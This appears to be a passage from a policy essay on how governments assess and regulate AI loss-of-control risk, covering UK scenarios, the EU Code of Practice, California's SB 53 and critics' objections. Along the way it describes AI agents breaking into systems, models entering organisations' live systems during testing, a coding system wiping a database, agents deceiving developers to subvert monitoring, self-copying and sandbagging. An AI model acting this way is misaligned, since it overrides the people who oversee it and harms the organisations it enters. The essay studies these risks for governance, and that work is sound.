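An official can use these futures to find where a policy would stop working. For example, a rule might require a person to approve every important decision an AI system makes about welfare payments. It could work well in "Augmented Growth", where people stay involved in most tasks. In "Transformation Economy", where AI pushes them out of most tasks, the approver might be clicking "yes" thousands of times a day. In "Take-Off", the system might also mislead the approver. The department could then look for a check that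 doesn't depend on one overworked person, without having to predict which future will occur.

But a department with limited money still has to choose which precautions to fund. If a precaution is essential in one scenario and useless in the other four, its value depends on how likely that one scenario is. Five scenarios printed side by side can also look equally likely, though nobody has claimed they are. An official who thinks the "Take-Off" scenario is absurd can ignore it without having to defend that judgement.

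The office finds that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm unless governments intervene, and that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, so they show what a policy might need to prevent but can't be used to forecast what will happen once ministers respond.

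The office justifies its method by separating risk from deep uncertainty, which it says more data cannot resolve. That claim is too strong for AI, because AISI's test results have already narrowed the range of what models could plausibly do next year, even though tests can't show whether "Take-Off" will happen. A department could use the scenarios to decide what to watch for and then use test results to update its plans.

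### How American and Australian assessors did it

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 selects risks by their potential severity. It requires the government to assess dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide or end it, with expert estimates for the next 30 years. RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

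The American list groups AI with very different risks than the British register does. The British register has no entry for asteroids, and most of its 89 risks would be far too small for the American list. RAND considered both the possibility that AI could disempower people and the ways it could worsen other dangers. RAND's assessment also covers a longer period, which gives a growing risk time to appear, but assessors still have no record of past cases for AI as they do for eruptions and asteroids.

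Researchers in Australia applied the British method directly to AI, asking 64 experts in AI and governance to assess five threats over the next five years. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) summarises the results. The experts put the chance of a harmful loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, which would be a 4 on the British scale. They were most worried about AI giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as the means to build biological weapons. They thought this had a 40 to 50 percent chance of causing harm, and that it would kill between 201 and 1,000 people or cost Australia $2 billion to $20 billion a year.

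The paper concludes that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequences. The likelihoods should be compared with care, because they are for events of different severity. The British government estimates the chance of a pandemic as bad as its worst-case scenario, which in the 2026 edition makes up to half the population ill. The Australian experts estimated the chance of a loss of control that would cause more than nine deaths or more than $20 million of damage. A catastrophic loss of control must be less likely than that. For example, if the chance of an event above the Australian threshold were 15 percent, and one in ten such events became catastrophic, a catastrophic loss of control would have a 1.5 percent chance and score 3.

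The study also defined loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues did. Its definition covers an AI company losing control of a model because the model copies itself, improves itself or gets past the measures meant to contain it. The definition doesn't require control to be hard to regain, so it could include the Hugging Face break-in.

Still, the exercise shows that officials could score the risk. They would have to specify the event, the period and the minimum level of harm, and that by itself would settle some of the arguments about the word "unlikely". The study also found a problem that doesn't depend on any probability estimate. Between 78 and 93 percent of the experts, depending on the threat, rated the Australian government's measures as inadequate. Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and aircraft, but according to the study nobody was responsible for the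 risks of general-purpose AI.

### Preparing for an incident

By October 2026 the British government had begun to plan for an AI emergency, even though its risk register still classed AI as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out the measures Narayan announced on 12 October. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and the government would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. The government would also extend the use of AI in its own cyber defences, where two pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses. Finally, it would consider changes to a cyber security bill then before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from risks that include loss of control.

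Narayan barely relied on the argument from a small probability. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* quotes him on the agent that had got into an Australian government website that year. He expected Britain's defences to be breached as well. Such a breach would be far less serious than the complete loss of control that Sunak described, and a minister can justify preparing for it as he would justify preparing for floods. The Liberal Democrats said the government had "failed to rise to the occasion" and called for an immediate pause in developing superintelligence. The two responses address different dangers. Better cyber defences may contain a rogue agent, but they would not stop a system that can defeat every defence people build.

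Existing plans would cover part of an agent incident. In one new scenario in the 2026 register, an attacker uses destructive software against a water company, which can then no longer see or control its own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that recovery could take several months, and that the government gives the scenario a 5 to 25 percent chance and a moderate impact. People would need bottled water whether a criminal or an AI agent had caused the failure. But the Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to, so the same agents might also get into an electricity company's systems before water tankers arrive.

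A response plan therefore needs warning signs that officials have agreed in advance. The Cabinet Office's plans for other catastrophic risks already contain thresholds for taking over the response, and an AI plan could use similar ones. Officials might step in when AI agents have entered the systems of several organisations, or when agents keep running after their developer has tried to stop them. An AI system that copied itself to outside computers without being asked would be an especially clear sign, since AISI had found no case of this by the end of 2025. Officials could apply these thresholds without estimating the probability of catastrophe, but someone would have to notice the signs in time.

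India's experience suggests that victims may not notice when an AI model enters their systems. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, in The New Indian Express, describes a warning from CERT-In, India's national team for cyber incidents. AI companies had told CERT-In that their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing, and had read business records that included personal data. The companies disclosed each incident after their own reviews, and none of the organisations seemed to have noticed. CERT-In has asked developers to isolate such tests, use made-up targets and passwords, stop a run automatically if an agent touches anyone else's system, and tell the victims. The automatic stop is also a useful alarm because it goes off at first contact, long before any visible damage.

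After an alarm, someone has to be able to stop the agents. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, say that an AI "kill switch" is still a metaphor, not proven engineering, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. They want scientists to establish whether people can safely shut down systems already in use, and what evidence would prove it. In one of the British government's existing national emergency exercises, officials could ask a company to stop every copy of a model it runs for a hospital, time the shutdown, and see whether the hospital can carry on without it.

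## How laws turn an unlikely scenario into duties

Legislators usually write safety laws after accidents, as they did with seat belts. A law on loss of control has to cover an event that has never happened in its severe form and may never happen. The European Union and California have both adopted rules for it since 2025 without first settling how likely it is.

### A danger that companies must always assess

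The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. This is close to expected loss, but the Act doesn't say how to combine the two. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the definition implies numbers, although the Act also applies risk to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. Deep uncertainty makes it hard to put numbers on loss of control.

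The Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and must significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The preamble mentions loss of control, using the same phrase, "unintended issues of control", that countries had agreed on at Bletchley Park (European Commission, *Recital 110*).

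The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is much more direct, naming loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories, but Meta is not. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

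Because the Code names loss of control as a systemic risk, companies that sign it can't start by disputing whether it is one. For most other dangers, a signatory lists what could go wrong and works out which items are systemic risks. A signatory whose executives agree with the experts who think loss of control will never happen still has to meet the Code's requirements for it.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm and, as Stix and colleagues note, does not require the loss to be permanent, so it covers bounded cases and even some minor ones. It fits passive loss of control less well. For example, a ministry that can no longer check its own budget could still technically shut down the model that writes it.

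### From a scenario to a decision

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that sets out what a signatory must do. Applied to loss of control, the main steps are:

1. Write scenarios in which the model leads to a loss of control.
2. Gather evidence from research, past incidents, forecasts and experts, and test the model. The tests should minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.
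3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
5. Proceed if it is. If not, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

A signatory has to go through the whole process at least once before it puts a model on the market.

The estimate in step 3 can be a number, a probability distribution or a few words. One of the Code's examples, "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", is as vague as Sunak's 2023 speech, which described loss of control in almost the same way.

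Signatories can make the decision in step 4 without that estimate. They have to define levels of risk, called tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose a developer sets its first tier at a model that completes half of a set of self-copying tasks, and its second at one that completes all of them and hides the copies. A model that completes 60 percent is in the first tier, so the developer has to apply the safeguards it planned for that tier. Two engineers can agree on that score even if their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand.

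The developer sets the tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. Unlike HSE, which set its own limit for major industrial accidents, the Code sets no limit, so a developer could set its tiers so high that every model it builds is acceptable. It would have to justify this in writing to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI for the Commission and gets an unredacted copy of the developer's safety framework. Before releasing a model, the developer must also explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

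The Code refers to the precautionary principle, but companies need only take current trends into account when they identify risks. The Code is stricter about proceeding, which a company may do only after determining that the risk is acceptable. This resembles the strong version of the principle, except that the company also judges its own proof, at least initially.

Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Regulators could check these forecasts within a few years and learn which companies predict their own progress well.

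### What Brussels has done with its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

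The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and says that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation of a model.

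On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. A recall would work well against a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it would do little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded or that has copied itself elsewhere.

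### California's harm threshold

Governor Newsom's advisers had recommended more openness from AI companies, and California's legislature acted on this in Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the bill's opening findings, the legislature states that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but gives no probability.

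The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
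- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a model poses a catastrophic risk only if it might cause great harm through one of the three listed kinds of conduct, so a model that evades control without risking such harm doesn't qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct side by side, as if any one of them were enough.

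An earlier draft set the limit at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law gives no calculation for either figure. The $1 billion is fairly close to the roughly $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues used to separate deviation from bounded loss of control. An AI system that shut a port for a month could exceed the $1 billion limit if the property damage was large enough, but a fall in a company's share price would not count. Because the law refers to a "single incident", it does not cover a country gradually becoming dependent on AI.

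The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. The framework must also cover the risk of models getting round oversight during internal use. About every three months, the companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. AISI's directors were worried about AI systems that help build their successors, and a company could use such a system internally for a long time before selling it.

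Loss of control appears again among the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control that injures one person is enough to require a report. But the law does not define "loss of control", so a developer has to decide whether an agent that ignored instructions and hurt somebody was out of control or just faulty.

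If the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, it could hardly count under that heading. It might count under another, which covers models that deceive their developers to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk and must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents were in a cyber evaluation, which was presumably not designed to make them cheat. A lawyer could argue either side, and some of the most informative incidents will probably be this ambiguous.

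A large developer that breaks California's law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest of these developers. As in the EU, companies choose their own risk thresholds, but California can penalise a company for failing to follow its published framework. This makes the commitments in the framework binding, but also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

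| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades control and helps cause the specified harm |
| Minimum harm | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Required likelihood | None for the four named risks | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
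| Who sets the acceptable level | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

Both training thresholds will become less accurate over time. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Many of these would be far from the frontier. If training methods improve at the slower rate Barnett cites, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about a third of that next year. It would then fall outside California's law without being any safer. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

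### New York, Washington and China

New York's RAISE Act also concerns catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. The Future of Privacy Forum compared an earlier version with California's law and found a narrower standard, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. This is an odd test for a tail risk, because a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening is not a probable consequence, however many people it would kill. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the final law would take effect on 1 January 2027, with developers registering from November.

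In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely various AI incidents are, including loss of control. But the bill's definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The coding system that wiped a company's database did that, so the department could accurately rate loss of control as certain. It would need a narrower definition to produce a useful estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe.

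China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control among its governing principles. The framework is guidance for companies, regulators and the people who write technical standards, and it has no legal force of its own. Neither does the accord that American companies signed at the White House a year later. Officials could write parts of the framework into binding rules, and having the principle in official guidance already would make that easier.

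### Three ways to write the rule

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its new model will evade control and kill 1,000 people. Under the EU's Code, the developer has to assess this possibility whatever it thinks of the odds, because the Code names the scenario. Naming scenarios works well when people can't agree on a probability, but it depends on the drafters choosing the right dangers. A company could do careful work on the four named risks and give much less thought to a fifth that nobody had foreseen.

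California relies more on a *harm threshold*. A possible thousand deaths is severe enough to count because it is well above the threshold of 50. The threshold excludes trivial failures and is much easier to agree on than a probability. Like the top band of the British register, it doesn't distinguish a large accident from extinction, but this matters little because the rule only decides who has to write a report.

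Words such as *foreseeable* and *material* make likelihood relevant again. The developer in this example has foreseen the danger, so it would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. It could still argue that a chance of 1 in 10,000 is not material. California's law doesn't define the word, and a court might reasonably decide that a smaller chance is enough when the harm is larger. Similarly, a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that loss of control is not "reasonably foreseeable" under the AI Act, although the preamble makes that harder.

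A foreseeability test on its own can also discourage research, because a company that studies a danger can no longer say it didn't foresee it. The Code and SB 53 partly avoid this problem by requiring large developers to look for dangers.

### Speculation and paperwork

The legal scholar Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the AI Act's term "systemic risk" names uncertainty without reducing it. Regulators borrowed the term from finance, where they can study real collapses such as the one in 2008. The systemic risks of general-purpose AI are speculative and diffuse by comparison. In Carey's view, the law appears to act but leaves private companies to decide whether the risks exist and how far they extend. The public may then assume that a model is safe because its developer has complied. Carey still thinks AI needs regulation, but criticises this approach.

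The objection is strongest where a company only has to write down an opinion. A developer that expects no trouble can enter "unlikely" and "high" without anyone learning anything from it. Some of these duties may also change little in practice. Carey notes that many developers already meet a good part of the Act's documentation requirements, and California's legislature found that the major companies were publishing safety frameworks before the law required it.

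Supporters of disclosure laws usually argue that governments can't track a danger that only companies can see. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues for SB 53 on the grounds that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they assess catastrophic risks. California's legislature also said that voluntary reporting had been too inconsistent to protect the public.

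Evaluations also cost little compared with a large company's revenue. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. If ten specialists each cost a hypothetical $2,000 a day, an evaluation of that length costs $400,000, less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for any company that takes in more than $500 million. The delay might matter more than the money to a company competing closely with others.

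Critics have a stronger point when they question whether anyone can use the information these laws collect. Just before the EU's powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The chairs of the Code had supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100. In California, incident reports are exempt from public records law, and the state will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Outside researchers will therefore get totals, with little of the detail needed to work out what nearly went wrong.

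Companies may also hesitate to be frank about the risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, said that industry warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The principle is fair, but it gives companies a reason to call the risk unlikely. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Because experts disagree so widely, almost any low estimate could pass as reasonable.

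Test scores and incident logs are harder to distort than risk estimates, so legislators probably learn more by asking companies what happened than by asking how worried they are. Near misses would be especially useful because precursor analysis depends on them. Under the Code, signatories commit to consider near misses when they identify risks, and to review their safety frameworks after a near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk. But their commitment to report events to the AI Office without undue delay covers only serious incidents.

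## Objections to the framing itself

Some critics think governments should not have called loss of control unlikely but extreme, whatever laws they went on to write about it. Some of these critics think the description gives a remote possibility too much attention, while others think it makes a probable disaster sound remote.

### Distraction from present harms

The day before Sunak's speech, a panel at the Royal Society complained that governments, developers and the media were focusing on existential risk at the expense of harms already happening. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that Ben Brooks, head of policy at Stability AI, objected to the focus on "a small basket of speculative risks". Gina Neff, who ran a centre for technology and democracy at Cambridge, warned that a few firms could end up dictating the terms of the economy, and said this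 was not on the summit's agenda. Andrew Pakes of the Prospect trade union objected that the organisers had left out workers and unions, even though AI could worsen prejudice in recruitment and discipline.

The editors of *Nature* had already made the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and act on today's risks. The House of Lords committee that thought people were exaggerating the existential danger also said that this danger must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article adds that the existential framing comes from wealthy parties in the global North, who can try to reduce future suffering while remaining ignorant of present suffering.

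These critics assume that ministers' attention is limited. A minister has only so many civil servants and so many hours in Parliament, and an hour spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on fixing a benefits system that wrongly accuses people of fraud.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

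Participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

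The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. "Not significant" means that, after a correction for the number of tests, the change could easily be due to chance.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
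| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent standard, three or four of those tests would look significant by luck alone. The only result that supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed the standard after correction and did not recur in June. By a rough calculation, the June figures are still consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so the experiments make a large distraction unlikely but can't rule out a slight one.

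Participants also consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. This is odd, because existential harms are supposed to be far worse, and Sunak's argument depends on that severity outweighing their low probability.

The experiments tested people's attitudes a few minutes after they had read some headlines. The critics care mainly about how a government divides its budget and how Parliament divides its time, which the experiments did not test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. A voter can worry about a second risk without worrying less about the first, but a government can't spend the same money on both.

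There is little direct evidence on whether concern about extreme risks has diverted money from present harms. The £100 million taskforce of 2023 focused particularly on systems that threatened public safety and global security, which fits the critics' account, but Sunak promised that the institute that replaced it would examine "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as extreme risks. Critics would also have to show that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms, when it might just as easily have gone to something unrelated to AI, such as roads.

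*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar gap in another version of the objection, which says that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and so distracts from real harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

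The two concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. The connection is closer for passive loss of control, since a ministry that can't explain its benefits algorithm today is partway to being unable to run without it. Active loss of control also became less speculative in 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, though most were presumably minor.

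Incident reports and independent checks help with both loss of control and present-day harms, but testing whether a model can copy itself does nothing for someone refused a job by a biased system. Ministers do have to choose between the two harms when funding such tests, and the critics are right that ministers can't decide on severity alone. But this objection only affects how much to spend on loss of control and doesn't make the risk any smaller.

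### Interested witnesses

Sunak cited the developers' own warnings, but critics can fairly ask why anyone should trust sellers about how powerful their product is. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) lists the motives that critics suspect. One is advertising, since an AI system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is to distract newspapers from stories about plagiarism or water use. A third is to limit competition, because if AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, a few large ones with political connections could keep the market to themselves.

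These suspicions grew in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that the three had usually disagreed about regulating AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another possible motive, that the companies want to slow their spending on a race nobody can win. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames the panic over that summer's break-in on people's willingness to believe stories the industry promotes about powerful agents.

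Bayes' rule shows how a source's interest in giving a warning affects the warning's weight as evidence. Suppose a company that gains from warnings would issue one 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent if it isn't. Its warning should raise a 1 percent estimate that the danger is real to only about 1.5 percent. If an academic with nothing to gain would give the same warning 50 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent if it isn't, the estimate should rise to 4.8 percent. The objection that companies gain from warnings therefore weakens their warnings without making them worthless, and it doesn't apply to people without that interest.

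There are many such witnesses. Alexander points out that most of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose median estimate was 10 percent, were academics with no company affiliation. Of all the respondents, 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The survey has the weaknesses described earlier, and the answers are not independent, because the respondents read many of the same papers. The academics also have interests of their own, such as grants for studying the danger, but they have no shares to promote.

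Alexander also argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in some cases before an AI industry existed. This is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, because people who already believed that AI would be enormously powerful were more likely to start companies to build it.

Departing employees fall somewhere in between, since they give up a salary but may keep shares. Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that Jacob Coxon, who worked on training Anthropic's models, resigned on 8 September 2026 over the industry's record on safety, and that many researchers publicly agreed with him. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market that November, and Zvi reports in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that Coxon pledged to donate his. Because he would then not profit from hype,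 his concerns are hard to dismiss as self-interested, though he could still be wrong.

Some company statements also run against the company's interest. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, OpenAI's first announcements about the Hugging Face attack made it look much less serious than the outside investigators' report did in August. The three writers campaign against superintelligence and are not neutral, but the order of events counts against the theory that companies stage such alarms.

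Actions that cost money would be better evidence than statements. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, WSOC-TV reports. The delay is some sacrifice, but a company could also accept it for the publicity.

The objection is strongest against proposals from companies. A company can be right that AI is dangerous and still propose the remedy that hurts its rivals most. Lucy Powell, a Labour frontbencher, had suggested licences for AI developers. In June 2023 she accepted that people had reason to fear licences would shut out newcomers and strengthen the big technology monopolies, according to The Independent's *AI has potential to create ‘dystopia or utopia’, minister says*. The laws governments have passed don't fit this pattern well. California puts most of its duties on the largest developers, so those duties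 don't apply to start-ups.

The British argument also depends less on the companies' opinions than it did in 2023, though AISI's directors still took many of the figures in their letter from the companies.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI that makes complete loss of control seem worth planning for. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they see it as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They don't think keeping control requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

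Narayanan and Kapoor start from the difference between what AI can do in a laboratory and what it does in the world. Someone invents a method, a company turns it into a product, and then people and organisations decide whether to use it. Each stage can only happen so fast. A model that reads scans better than a radiologist still has to be made into a medical device, satisfy a regulator and fit into a hospital's routines, and people can correct mistakes along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

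If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, step 1 of Sunak's argument is doubtful, because he described a loss of control to superintelligence. But they also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Someone can correctly predict the median and be badly wrong about the tail. For example, the median household has no house fires, but households still buy insurance against them. To refute Sunak, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that the extreme outcome is impossible or negligibly likely, which they can't do with evidence about how fast hospitals adopt software.

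They recommend building resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", as quoted in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay. They contrast it with non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint. Enriched uranium is a good chokepoint for nuclear weapons, but AI has none because the main techniques are public and the models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best.

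Governments that tried to enforce non-proliferation would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open models, then on paid access, and perhaps on researchers' movements. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat those restrictions, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected every other defence. Because training keeps getting cheaper, Barnett concludes that governments should restrict AI while they still can, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prepare for the restrictions to fail.

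Societies can build resilience without predicting a particular disaster. When worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, companies patched software faster, tested it automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not ration computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. The same approach to biological weapons would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether the customer got instructions from an AI model or a textbook. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer from criminals, foreign states and uncontrolled AI agents, so the money spent on defense isn't wasted if one of these threats never appears.

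Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's transition was painful, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that the American government has underinvested in resilience. Resilience requires many agencies and businesses to work together, while a president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

The approach suits a bounded loss of control very well. It is much less useful against a strict loss of control, because humanity could not recover from extinction. In the worst case, its value depends on stopping a dangerous system before the harm becomes irreversible.

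That is why the events of 2026 matter to this dispute. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now see an urgent need for policies to prevent loss of control, including making companies liable for what their agents do.

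Narayanan and Kapoor also think the incidents support their belief that AI's dangers grow continuously. The agents misbehaved visibly and were bad at hiding it while they were still far from able to do serious harm, and the public reacted strongly. They would therefore spend more on controlling agents from outside, through isolation and monitoring, than on alignment, which means giving agents the right goals. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, though more capable agents will need better ones.

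*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, disputes the claims that control is enough without alignment and that AI's progress and spread have strict speed limits. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who saw a meaningful risk in the near term, argues in his 2026 lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed in that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

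The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about whether the missing elements would appear gradually, in incidents that people could survive and learn from. A system that had learned to hide its intentions could break that pattern, because the next visible incident might be the serious one. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) himself says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Four months later, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about that possibility.

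### Too reassuring

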